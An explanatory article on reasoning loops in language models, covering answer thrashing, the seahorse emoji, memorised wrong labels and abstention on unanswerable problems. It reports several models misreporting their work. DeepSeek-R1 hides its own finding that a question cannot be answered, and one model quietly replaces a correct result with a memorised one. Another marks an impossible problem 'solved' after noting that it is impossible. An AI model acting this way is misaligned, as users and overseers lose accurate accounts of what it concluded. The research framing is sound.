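# Why language models keep retrying failed reasoning, and whether they can say why

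## What does it mean for a language model to get stuck in its reasoning?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out their reasoning before they answer. Sometimes a model gets stuck and repeats a step that has already failed, switches back and forth between two answers, or restarts the same attempt over and over until it reaches the limit on how much it can write. This wastes computing time and ruins answers. It also looks similar to rumination, the repetitive thinking that psychologists study in people.

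An invented example shows it at its simplest. A model has to check a receipt with three items, at 47, 38 and 26 pounds, and a printed total of 111. It writes:

> 47 + 38 = 75, and 75 + 26 = 101. The printed total is 111, so something is wrong. Let me start again. 47 + 38 = 75, and 75 + 26 = 101. That is not 111. Let me redo this. First, 47 plus 38 makes 75. Adding 26 gives 101. That is still not 111. Maybe I should go more slowly. 47 and 38 come to 75, and 26 more is 101. Let me try one more time. 47 + 38 = 75 ...

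The printed total is right, since 47 and 38 make 85, and the model fails to carry the ten in every attempt. Real reasoning traces can look much like this. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model, OpenThinker-3 1.5B, a contest problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model misapplied the rule for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, restarted the analysis and made the same mistake again, repeating the cycle several times.

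Such a trace raises two questions. Why does the model go back to a step that has just failed? And if someone later asks it what went wrong, does its answer come from what happened inside it, or is it only a plausible story?

### How the text comes about

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in everything so far, the question and its own earlier output alike, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of steps, each conditional on all the tokens before it:

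P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

In this procedure, a model can't delete what it has written. It can add "that was wrong" after a bad line, but the line stays in the input to every later step. By the time the model in the example starts its last attempt, its input contains the incorrect sum 47 + 38 = 75 four times, and the correct answer, 85, doesn't appear at all.

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives each candidate token i a score uᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using P(i) = exp(uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/t), where t is the temperature. With two candidates scoring 2 and 1, the higher one gets 73% of the probability at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Loops are most common at or near a temperature of zero.

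A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, before or apart from the answer. It often helps, but it uses many more tokens. In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a set of programming problems with and without a chain of thought. The model solved 62% of them on the first try with the chain of thought and 41% without it, and the average output grew from about 2,200 tokens to about 9,400 when the chain of thought was on.

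Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes the usual training method as fine-tuning on worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the results, and training makes the kind of text that led to high scores more probable. A cheaper method is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the written traces of a larger one. OpenThinker-3 1.5B, the model with the divisibility problem, was trained this way on traces from a model about twenty times its size.

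This training tends to reward or pass on the habit of backtracking. Hu and colleagues describe work that lists backtracking and verification among the habits that let a model benefit from reinforcement learning. So a reasoning model writes "wait, let me check" partly because such phrases often preceded a right answer during training. Pipis and colleagues suspect that traces full of backtracking and reflection are also prone to loops.

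Repetition is older than reasoning models. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and used software to search for a highly probable continuation. The output repeated the name of a Mexican university again and again. They also found that the probability of a repeated phrase rises with each repetition, for nearly every phrase they tried, including randomly sampled ones. Larger models and better training data later made the problem milder, but Pipis and colleagues write that severe looping re-emerged with reasoning models. It was still a problem in 2026, when *Jais 3*, the report on a family of six Arabic-centred models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, described a separate training stage against "doom loops" for every model.

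### Kinds of spiral

The terms "doom loop", "circular reasoning" and "degeneration" overlap, and different papers define them differently. "Spiral" is a convenient general name for any stretch of reasoning that keeps returning to a failed attempt without making progress.

A verbatim loop is a spiral in which the same words recur. Verbatim loops are the easiest kind to count, and most published numbers are about them. Pipis and colleagues mark a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) also requires the output to reach the token limit, so a deliberate restatement or a repeated equation does not count if the model then finishes normally. *Don't Repeat Yourself*, a 2026 paper on stopping verbatim loops, places the problem mainly in long chats, small models run on people's own machines, and models compressed to save memory.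 In *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues distinguish loops of digits, which occur in every type of model they tested, from loops of whole statements, which occur mostly in reasoning models.

In a restating loop, a model repeats the same idea or derivation in different words. Pipis and colleagues saw one form of this when they asked OpenThinker-3 1.5B to pair twelve letters into six two-letter words and work out a probability. The model counted the pairings correctly, but then kept re-deriving that each word is a pair of letters in alphabetical order. Eventually it repeated that statement verbatim and never escaped the loop. Rewording seems to typically come before exact repetition. In the statement loops that Duan and colleagues analysed, sentences with different wording but much the same meaning began to cycle before any text repeated exactly. The invented receipt trace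 contains both kinds of repetition, since its first restart copies the sum word for word and the next two reword it.

Counting repeated strings will miss many restating loops. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a strict detector classified 86% of the outputs that hit the token limit as loops, and a manual check suggested that the true share was higher. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) has a separate category for runs in which the model was still correcting itself when the budget ran out but had not started repeating a fixed string. Exact repetition can also be correct. For example, a model that correctly writes out the decimal expansion of 1/7 will keep repeating the same six digits.

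Anthropic introduced the term "answer thrashing" in the 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) for its model Claude Opus 4.6. When a model thrashes, its reasoning swings between two candidate answers, and it often writes one right after working out the other. In Anthropic's example, the model works out 24 but keeps writing 48. In the receipt case, by contrast, the model never reaches the right number.

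Some failures come with distressed language. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes a test in which a command-line tool returned no output whatever the model typed. The model made 847 attempts and left comments in its code such as "# This is getting desperate". Distressed language is little help in identifying the kind of failure, because it can accompany a loop, thrashing or neither, and it can also be absent, as in the receipt trace.

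### Overthinking, backtracking and a working test

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer, and it need not be a loop. Huang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that accuracy often rises with the first stretch of extra reasoning and then falls. *Know When to Stop* (2026) uses four signs to detect overthinking: repetition, hedging, abandonment of an approach, and self-contradiction. Only repetition has much to do with loops. *ARBOR* (2026), a study of where long chains of thought go wrong, found that between a sixth and a third of the failing traces had at some point contained a complete, correct solution, which the model then left for another attempt and seldom came back to. A model that does this is not stuck in the ordinary sense, because it has moved on to a worse attempt.

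Useful backtracking is harder to separate from a spiral because the two look alike. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) defines a backtrack as a local act of reconsideration, such as retracting a tentative conclusion, revisiting an assumption, redoing a derivation, or switching to another line of attack. By that definition, each restart in the receipt trace is a backtrack. The study, which draws on 6,000 traces from a single small model, treats a little self-correction as healthy and repeated, more serious backtracks clustered late in a trace as a concern. Neither the word "wait" nor length is a reliable sign of a spiral. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) finds that repetition rises with the length of the reasoning, but also notes that harder problems call for longer reasoning and that some repetition is unavoidable in any long text.

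A better test is whether the new attempt uses any information that the last one lacked. After its first attempt, the model with the receipt has a new fact: its result is short by exactly ten. An attempt that used this fact would look for a dropped carry, but none of the restarts uses it. *Speculative Probing* (2026) applied nearly the same criterion. It had an AI judge flag chains of thought that reach an answer and then keep revisiting the same reasoning without any new information, and it instructed the judge to ignore length and complexity.

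Applying the test takes some judgement. Adding up a column a second time is a sensible check even if the method stays the same, since a slip might not recur, though the check is weaker if the model can see its first attempt. By the fourth time, there is very little left to learn. In the 847 attempts with the dead tool, the model tried writing output into file names, then network ports, then internet address look-ups. Each of these was a new idea, so many of the attempts pass the test even though the run as a whole made no progress.

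The damage from repetition depends mostly on whether the model gets out of it. *ARBOR* finds that when a model merely re-establishes a step from much earlier, the repetition adds few tokens beyond its own and harms the answer less than the other failures in the study. But *Jais 3* is surely right that a response that loops until the token limit never reaches an answer.

### Looking inside the model

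The text a model writes can show that it keeps going back, but usually not why. Researchers look for the reason in activations, the numbers a model computes internally at each token. A model has many layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another, and the last layer's numbers are used to compute a score for each possible next token.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads some property from a model's activations. Duan and colleagues trained probes on two open models to tell looping passages from normal ones. The probes were right more than 99% of the time, though this is less impressive because the looping text was already repeating. Hu and colleagues describe other probes that read whether the model's answer is correct. A successful probe of either kind shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

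A feature is a direction in the model's activations, or a particular pattern of values, that tends to be active for one recognisable concept. Anthropic found one in Claude Opus 4.6 that it labelled "say 48", and another for panic and anxiety. These labels are the researchers' interpretations of the passages where each feature is active. They should be treated with some caution, because the panic feature was also active in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. An attribution graph maps which features contributed to a particular output token. In the thrashing case, the graph linked the written "48" to the "say 48" feature, which was already active in the problem statement.

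Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes, to see what changes. It tests cause more directly than the other tools here because it changes the activations, rather than only observing them as a probe does. If adding a supposed "start again" direction makes the model restart more often, and subtracting it makes the model carry on, the direction probably plays a part in restarting. Hu and colleagues list studies that have found directions controlling reflection in this way, and include a warning that steering too strongly can return the model to its original behaviour.

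All of this requires access to the model's internals. Duan and colleagues could count loops in commercial models from Google and Anthropic through public interfaces, but they used open models for their internal analysis. Much of the evidence about mechanisms therefore comes from fairly small open models, or from developers examining their own models.

The same tools can help researchers study what a model says about itself. Suppose someone asks the model with the receipt why it kept adding the same numbers, and it replies that it wanted to be careful. This reply is a self-explanation, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what caused the restarts. The model might have produced it by rereading its own trace, as any outsider could, or by repeating what people tend to say when they redo a sum. The reply would show introspective access only if the internal state it reported had caused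 the report. A sincere-sounding explanation produced without such access to the real cause is a confabulation. If researchers had caused the restarts by steering the model, and it still attributed them to carefulness, they would have good reason to call its reply a confabulation.

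## Why can a model work out the right answer and still write the wrong one?

The model with the receipt never reaches the right total, so each restart repeats an ordinary mistake. In some other spirals, the model writes the wrong token although the right content is in its activations or even in its own text. Two such cases come with an analysis of the model's internals. In one, from the autumn of 2025, users asked chatbots for a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, and got a string of wrong ones. The other is Claude Opus 4.6's answer thrashing, in which it switched back and forth between 24 and 48.

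### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes emoji for a tropical fish, a dolphin, an octopus and a horse, but not for a seahorse. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a website that tests models on the seahorse emoji, traces the case to a post on X about ChatGPT 5 on 6 September 2025. When other people tried it, several models wrote that the emoji existed, produced a different one, wrote that it was wrong and tried again. In one GPT-5 reply that circulated online, the model produced a unicorn, a dragon, a shrimp and a horse, then gave a jellyfish as its final answer and retracted that too.

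Some models got stuck on a single emoji. SeahorseBench recorded a trace in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, proposes the dolphin at least a dozen times and twice correctly states that the symbol is a dolphin.

The researcher Theia Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, offers two guesses about why models say a seahorse emoji exists. Many people also misremember one, and models may have picked up the belief from them. Or models may have generalised from the other sea animals in Unicode, as a person might. A false belief would explain why a model says the emoji exists, but not why a model that can tell a fish from a seahorse writes the fish, or why it writes another wrong animal after pointing out the error.

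Vogel's explanation, in a 2025 blog post called *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, relies on a tool called the logit lens. The lens feeds the numbers from an earlier layer into the output layer, the final scoring step, as if the model had stopped there, and lists the tokens that would have scored highest. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2. In the notation of *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), slightly simplified, it is

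p(token | hˡ) = softmax(O hˡ)

where hˡ is the list of numbers (the vector) at layer l, O holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax is the exponential formula that turns scores into probabilities.

Spicker's *The Model Has No Seahorse* (2026) describes Vogel's finding that, in its late layers, the model builds a vector that works like "seahorse" plus "emoji". This method works for a horse, because "horse" plus "emoji" is close to the vector of a real emoji, but there is no seahorse emoji to match. According to Brian Huang's explanation, reproduced in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the output layer takes the dot product of the model's vector with every token's vector and selects the closest token, which here is a fish.

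In an invented example with three emoji, each vector has only three numbers, which measure how strongly it points towards the sea, horses and emoji. The model has built the vector (2, 1, 2) for the seahorse emoji. A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results.

| Emoji | Its vector | Dot product with (2, 1, 2) | Probability at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish | (1, 0, 1) | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 | 49% |
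| Dolphin | (0.8, 0, 1) | 1.6 + 0 + 2 = 3.6 | 33% |
| Horse | (0, 1, 1) | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 18% |

The fish wins. If the vocabulary had a seahorse emoji at (1, 1, 1), it would score 5 and take 57% of the probability. Without one, the emoji that do exist share the whole 100% between them. The probabilities give no warning that something is missing, because they depend only on the gaps between the scores. Lowering every score by the same amount c changes nothing:

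exp(uᵢ − c) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ − c) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

So a set of candidates that all fit badly can produce the same probabilities as a set that all fit well. Spicker argues that the final layer still contains information about how good the match is, and that the output step discards it. That is true in the toy example, where the best score is 4 when it could have been 5. Spicker doesn't test whether such a gap could be detected from a real model's scores.

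The error shows up only at the next step, after the software has added the fish to the text and the model takes it in as input. A fish doesn't fit after "here is the seahorse emoji", so something like "wait, that's a tropical fish" becomes a likely continuation. But the retry starts from the same request and the same set of emoji.

Suppose each rejection takes 1 off the score of the rejected emoji. The fish drops to 3, so the dolphin wins at 3.6. The dolphin then drops to 2.6, which leaves the fish and the horse tied at 3, so the model may propose the fish again. Spicker describes real replies like this, where the growing text pushes the model away from each wrong emoji until it falls into a cycle or gives up. If rejections didn't change the scores, the model would keep proposing the same emoji, which is roughly what gpt-oss-20b did with the dolphin.

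### Doubts about the seahorse explanation

Vogel's post is one researcher's blog analysis, and its central claim is harder to establish than it looks because the logit lens can only list tokens that exist. There is no seahorse emoji, so Vogel has to infer the combined vector from the tokens that do score well. Earlier layers may also store their numbers in a different format from the output layer's, which can make the readings misleading. An experimenter could test the claim by replacing the "seahorse" part of the vector with "horse" and checking whether a horse emoji follows, but Spicker doesn't mention such a test.

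Like the other tools for looking inside a model, the lens needs access to the weights, the numbers set during training. Spicker lists GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 as the models in the analysis. Only Llama 3 has public weights, so for the rest the explanation is an extrapolation from similar behaviour, though a reasonable one because the models work in much the same way.

The model also mistakenly treats the seahorse emoji as real, and without that mistake there would be nothing to retry. Spicker therefore goes too far in treating the failure as purely one of output, as if the model's knowledge of the world were correct and only its vocabulary were lacking. In one response on SeahorseBench, a model gave the emoji's Unicode number as U+1F99B, which belongs to the hippopotamus. A missing token can't explain that error, because a model can write any number with ordinary digits.

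Even the phrase "missing token" is a simplification. Many models can assemble rare characters from smaller pieces, but no sequence of pieces means "seahorse emoji". Spicker's companion example, the word "ununderstandable", has a similar weakness. Users in a Reddit thread reported that models denied it was a word or got its meaning wrong, though Spicker could not verify all the reports. Even if the reports are accurate, a model can spell "ununderstandable" from pieces, so the vocabulary doesn't lack it in the way it lacks a seahorse emoji.

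Others have explained the retries differently. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* quotes a commentator named van der Meulen, who attributes them more to habit. Training data contain many statements followed by corrections, so once the model has written a fish emoji, a correction is the most likely continuation. This is probably part of the explanation, and it accounts for the wording. But models don't usually correct themselves after writing a dolphin emoji that someone asked for, so the correction must also depend on the mismatch between the emoji requested and the one written. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* describes the replies as a chatbot bending the truth to satisfy its user. That might explain why the model says the seahorse emoji exists, but it doesn't easily explain why the model contradicts itself straight afterwards.

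The evidence on newer models is thin. Spicker wrote in March 2026 that any major chatbot would probably still give a reader a wrong emoji, but included no counts or transcripts. One user of GPT-5's slower thinking mode reported that it concluded, after nearly two minutes, that no such emoji exists. A model that reaches this conclusion can stop retrying, because it can write that the emoji doesn't exist.

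### Working out 24 and writing 48

In the Claude case, the right token exists and the model writes it several times. Anthropic's published example comes from the training of Claude Opus 4.6, on a problem about the area of a triangle. The model reaches the equation −½S = −12, where S is used to find the area. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, but the model writes S = 48, puts a tick beside it, and remarks that this is interesting. It then writes out the multiplication, gets 24, agrees with that result, and gives 48 as its final answer.

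From there the model alternates between 24 and 48 in the transcript, which Anthropic prints with gaps. The model writes "I keep writing 48 by accident", then apologises for the confusion and gives the answer as 48 again. It switches to capitals, blames a demon, and decides to accept 48 and move on. Then it says it was only kidding, writes 24, and writes 48 once more. Finally it says it will type 48 because its fingers are possessed. The answer the user would see derives S = 24 in one line and gives the area as 48 in the next.

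In the printed parts, the model gets 24 whenever it writes out the multiplication. When it states the answer to the problem, it mostly writes 48, and the exceptions come just after it has complained about or retracted a 48. This is plausible behaviour for a system that predicts one token at a time. After "(-12)(-2) =", the last few tokens almost entirely determine what comes next, but after "the area of triangle XYZ is", the whole problem and anything the model has learned about it have more influence.

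The model had learned a wrong answer in training. Anthropic found that the problem's label, the stored answer used to score attempts in reinforcement learning, was incorrect, so the model earned a higher reward for 48 than for 24. No sound derivation leads to 48, so training could raise the score only by tying the problem more or less directly to that number. Meanwhile, other problems with correct labels kept rewarding good algebra. Anthropic writes that this "seems to have set up a conflict" between the stored answer and the model's reasoning. The printed attempt ended in 48, so the scoring would have counted it as a success, and training would then have made similar text, including the mention of a demon, slightly more likely.

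Experiments with deliberately wrong labels suggest how a model can store a wrong answer and keep a working method. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on reasoning tasks with some examples mislabelled. On those examples, the models at first tended to give the answer that correct reasoning leads to, and memorised the wrong label only later in training. The researchers then restored neurons to their values from before memorisation to find the one that mattered most to each memorised answer. They call the typical result an "outlier heuristic", in which a neuron follows a regular pattern across examples but makes an exception for the mislabelled one. This setting is much simpler than the training of Opus 4.6, but the results are consistent with memorisation adding an exception and leaving the reasoning in place.

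Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals supports the same conclusion. The "say 48" feature in the attribution graph was active before there was any algebra, so an algebra mistake could not have activated it. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, to a token from the problem statement. The oracle described it roughly as a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

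An oracle's output is still text from a language model, and a model might produce "classic geometry problem" for any question about a triangle. The 48 is much harder to dismiss. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the 48 can't have come from anything the model wrote later. If the model hadn't already worked it out, the remaining explanation is that 48 appears in the problem itself, which Anthropic doesn't print.

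An intervention would strengthen the evidence, but Anthropic doesn't report suppressing the "say 48" feature to see whether the model then writes 24. The published analysis also covers only one transcript. Features related to panic and frustration were active in some thrashing episodes, but they don't explain where the 48 came from. An interview in which Opus 4.6 described thrashing as something external overriding its computation doesn't explain it either, because the model was commenting on thrashing in general.

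The stored answer doesn't need a large advantage for this to happen. Suppose the model has a 73% chance of writing 48 each time it states its answer, the same chance as the higher-scoring token in the earlier temperature example. It will then write 24 about 27% of the time, but the chance of writing it three times in a row is only about 2%, so the model is unlikely to settle on the right answer for long. Real scores shift as the text grows, though, and the complaints in the transcript seem to make 24 more likely for a moment.

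### How common is it?

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in the training of Claude Opus 4.5. It did not see such distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and it doesn't expect the behaviour to arise often outside training. That makes sense if mislabelled training problems are the main cause, since users will rarely ask those exact questions. But Anthropic's statement covers only visible distress, so it would not include a model that worked out one number and reported another without showing any distress.

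Other models do sometimes work out the right answer and then quietly write the wrong one. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote existing maths problems to ask for a different quantity, with a new answer. Models sometimes gave the old answer anyway, which the paper calls answer anchoring. In one example, the model works out that 100 − 101 = −1, which is correct for the new problem. It then writes that a number of feet can't be negative and changes the sum to 100 − |−1| = 20, although this equals 99. Its final answer is 20, the solution to the original problem. The model doesn't flag the error or retry, and a reader who only skimmed the working might miss the switch.

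*ReverseMath* reports more of this on older collections of problems, such as MATH-500, than on newer ones, such as AIME 2025. This fits the idea that models memorised the answers, because older problems are more likely to have been in the training data. In some cases, though, the model could have copied the number from the question, because reversing a problem often means stating its old answer as a given. The 20 in the example might have come from either memory or the question.

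The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest figures on thrashing. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in something like 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6. This implies a rate of around 0.03% for Opus 4.6. Both rates are rough, since Anthropic gives the first only as an order of magnitude. Mythos Preview usually recovers and gives the user the correct output, but occasionally it gives up and returns an empty answer, such as an empty list.

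The same card reports that Mythos Preview also thrashed over variable names in code, so wrong labels don't explain every case. Anthropic now suspects memorised sequences more broadly. A model that has seen a stretch of code many times with one variable name may keep writing that name even after it has settled on another. Another numerical example is less clear-cut than 24 and 48. *Section 5*, an outside summary of the card's chapter on model welfare, describes the model repeatedly writing 81.0 mW when it knows that the answer is 810 mW. A wrong label could be the cause, but the two answers have the same digits in the same order, so a strong habit of writing one decimal place might also explain the error.

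Memorised material can also replace a model's own work without any struggle. The benchmarks section of the Mythos Preview card describes a software-repair problem for which the model derived, built and tested its own solution, then submitted a patch with exactly the same helper functions as the official one. Anthropic lists this as a sign of memorisation. The memorised solution was presumably correct, so the result would not have prompted a retry.

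Less information is available about later models. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes the model's affect in training as neutral to mildly positive, but gives no rate for thrashing. A general description of affect can't substitute for that rate, since an event that happens once in ten thousand transcripts would hardly change the description.

### Why noticing the error is not enough

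A retry could correct the triangle answer but not the seahorse one. There is no seahorse emoji, so a model that treats it as real can keep trying until it runs out of tokens. In the triangle problem, the correct answer, 24, was available each time the model stated its answer, so a retry had a real chance of succeeding. This may be why Mythos Preview usually recovers from thrashing.

In both cases the model correctly writes that its last output was wrong, but writing this doesn't remove the cause. The model writes the fish because it was asked for something that doesn't exist and has a fixed vocabulary. It writes 48 because training stored a link between the problem and that number in its weights. The request, the problem and the weights all stay the same while the model writes, so a correction only shifts the scores for the tokens that follow. Sometimes that's enough to produce 24. But a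 complaint such as "I keep writing 48" can also make the error more likely, because it adds another 48 to the input.

Rechecking the working is also of little use. It could have helped with the receipt, but in the triangle problem the model multiplied correctly every time it spelled out the calculation, so there was no error there to find. It needed to copy the 24 from the line where it derived it to the line where it gave the answer. With the seahorse, the model needed to drop the assumption behind the request, and it could correctly identify a dolphin without doing so.

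Developers can remove some of these causes before the model writes anything. Correcting the label on the triangle problem would have stopped training from rewarding 48. But it wouldn't have prevented the thrashing over variable names, if Anthropic is right that memorised sequences of any kind can cause it.

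## What do models do with a problem that has no solution?

A request for a seahorse emoji looks ordinary but is impossible to fulfil. Maths problems can also look ordinary but have no solution, and researchers have made thousands of them, usually by altering problems that had one.

A model can fail to solve three kinds of problem, which differ in how many answers fit the information given. If a premise is missing, several answers fit. For example, Kyle paid $19.50 for one of last year's bestsellers, and the model must find the original price. If the conditions contradict each other, no answer fits, as in "A rectangle has sides of 3 cm and 4 cm and an area of 15 cm². How long is its diagonal?" A problem beyond the model's ability has an answer that the model can't find. One example is the contest problem about numbers divisible by 22, on which OpenThinker-3 1.5B kept misapplying the same rule.

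A good reply to the book question would ask about the discount, and a good reply about the rectangle would point out that 3 × 4 isn't 15. Researchers call both abstention, which means giving no definite answer and instead explaining why, asking for more information or admitting to not knowing. Abstaining may be a mistake when a problem is hard but solvable, because the next attempt could work.

### Questions with a missing premise

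Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a missing premise by what its removal does. If F(P, Q) is the set of answers to question Q that follow from the premises P, then removing the premise Pᵢ makes the question unanswerable when

|F(P, Q)| = 1 but |F(P \ {Pᵢ}, Q)| ≠ 1

With the discount included, exactly one price for the book follows. Without it, many prices are possible and none follows.

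They made four sets of such questions. One has 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). Another has 300 primary-school problems with the questions swapped around, so that a story about cookies ends by asking how many pencils someone has. For the other two, they removed a number from 582 word problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths, and a condition from 58 competition problems. They then tested seven reasoning models and five ordinary ones. These are some of the results for the GSM8K questions:

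| Model | Reasoning model | Average tokens, complete question | Average tokens, number removed | Abstained when number removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

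Most reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a problem was missing a number, while the ordinary models wrote about the same amount or less. The extra text didn't help the reasoning models abstain. OpenAI's o1 was an exception, since it abstained slightly more often than any ordinary model.

DeepSeek-R1 abstained much more often when the gap was obvious. It abstained on 84% of the questions about the wrong subject, but on only 4% of the damaged competition problems. It abstained on only 6% of the formulas, though the scoring there was harsh. The judge, GPT-4o, had instructions to count a formula with variables as an answer, so a model that sensibly left ln(a + b) unchanged would have failed.

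DeepSeek-R1's attempt at the book question shows how the model uses its tokens. It first guesses that a book from last year might be on sale, then points out that the question gives no discount. It considers sales tax. It writes that the problem may be incomplete, in which case nobody could work out the price, and then suggests a standard discount of perhaps 25%. It then asks whether the question belongs to a longer set, whether it is a trick, and whether the original price was just $19.50. It rereads the question and writes an equation with two unknowns, which gets it no closer to an answer. Dozens of paragraphs later it returns to sales tax and calls the problem confusing, before settling on 25% and answering $26. Its reply to the user presents the discount as a common assumption and omits the earlier conclusion that the price can't be determined, whereas GPT-4o asked for the discount.

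This early doubt is typical. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o check each reasoning step for any suspicion that the question lacked something. It found such suspicion in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces on the GSM8K questions, on average at about the second step. The exact rate is uncertain, because GPT-4o's verdicts were so unstable that they ran it three times. The published rates also don't cover how often it finds such doubts when nothing is missing. But even if the 95.5% is far off, doubt would still be much more common than abstention.

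Not all of these traces are loops. DeepSeek-R1 used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per answer when a number was missing and 4 times otherwise, which suggests a lot of guessing. In another model, s1.1-32B, the average similarity between steps rose only from 0.45 to 0.50. Many of the guesses about the book are new, but none can supply the missing discount, so the reasoning makes no progress even where it doesn't repeat itself. The open models also ran with greedy decoding, which encourages loops and may have lengthened some answers.

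### Does reasoning training help or harm?

The models in the table differ in many ways besides reasoning training. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison between two reasoning models and the ordinary models they came from. They compared DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B.

Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some ask about things nobody knows, while others rest on a false premise or depend on recent events or personal opinion. Others don't make clear what the user wants or leave out a detail, such as a question that asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that abstained on everything would do well on that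 measure alone, so the benchmark also includes answerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a sample of 8,220 prompts, of which 3,678 were unanswerable.

The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even in maths and science, the subjects of much of their training. Raising s1.1's thinking limit from 512 tokens to 4,096 made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained no more often on the GSM8K questions and less often on another set of maths problems. The results for o1 were mixed. A small language model judged all the replies and matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little, but the judge's errors are unlikely to explain a 24% drop.

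Two pairs is a small sample, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs from six model families and reached much the same conclusion. Reasoning models were less reliable at abstaining than at answering, and the gap was larger than in their ordinary counterparts, even though the prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop if it was. The models typically identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued.

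They also gave people questions of this kind. The 83 participants in the analysis spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and identified both kinds at rates well above chance. But unlike the models, each participant first had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", which makes it much easier to stop.

### Newer models, contradictions and missing tools

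Reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary models also answer impossible questions. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, tested six ordinary open models on 1,102 maths problems made unsolvable by removing a condition or adding a contradiction. When told only to solve the problem step by step, two Qwen3 models abstained about a quarter of the time and the others seldom did. All six abstained far more often when the prompt allowed them to call a problem unsolvable, though they also rejected some solvable problems. The results combine both types of unsolvable problem, so they don't show whether contradictions are easier to catch than missing conditions.

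Two other studies, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) and *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), report that a model's activations often indicate that a problem is unsolvable even when its reply gives an answer. So a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to detect that the problem has no solution.

The best recent models can do much better. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In half the problems, the load was more than the beam could carry or the speed was high enough to burst the disk, so at least one requested quantity had no valid value. The models had to mark each reply "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems, GPT-6 Astra rejected 69,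 and none of the three rejected a solvable one.

Claude Opus 5, a slightly older model, rejected only one of 20 impossible beam problems. It solved all 20 of the possible ones and calculated the collapse limit accurately when asked for only that. In one reply, it wrote that a load factor of 2.211 was above the limit of about 1.701, but still gave a value for the bending moment left after unloading and marked the problem "solved". As with the triangle problem, the model stated the right conclusion but didn't use it in its final answer.

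On a new set of designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs when asked for full answers, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the structure could reach the load or speed. One possible reason is that "cannot solve" applied to the whole reply, so rejecting a beam meant giving up three other answers that were still valid. Yang and Wang tested this by varying how many valid answers a rejection would give up. Opus 5 rejected 14 of 20 impossible beams when there were none and 18 of 20 when there were three, whereas this explanation predicts fewer rejections with three.

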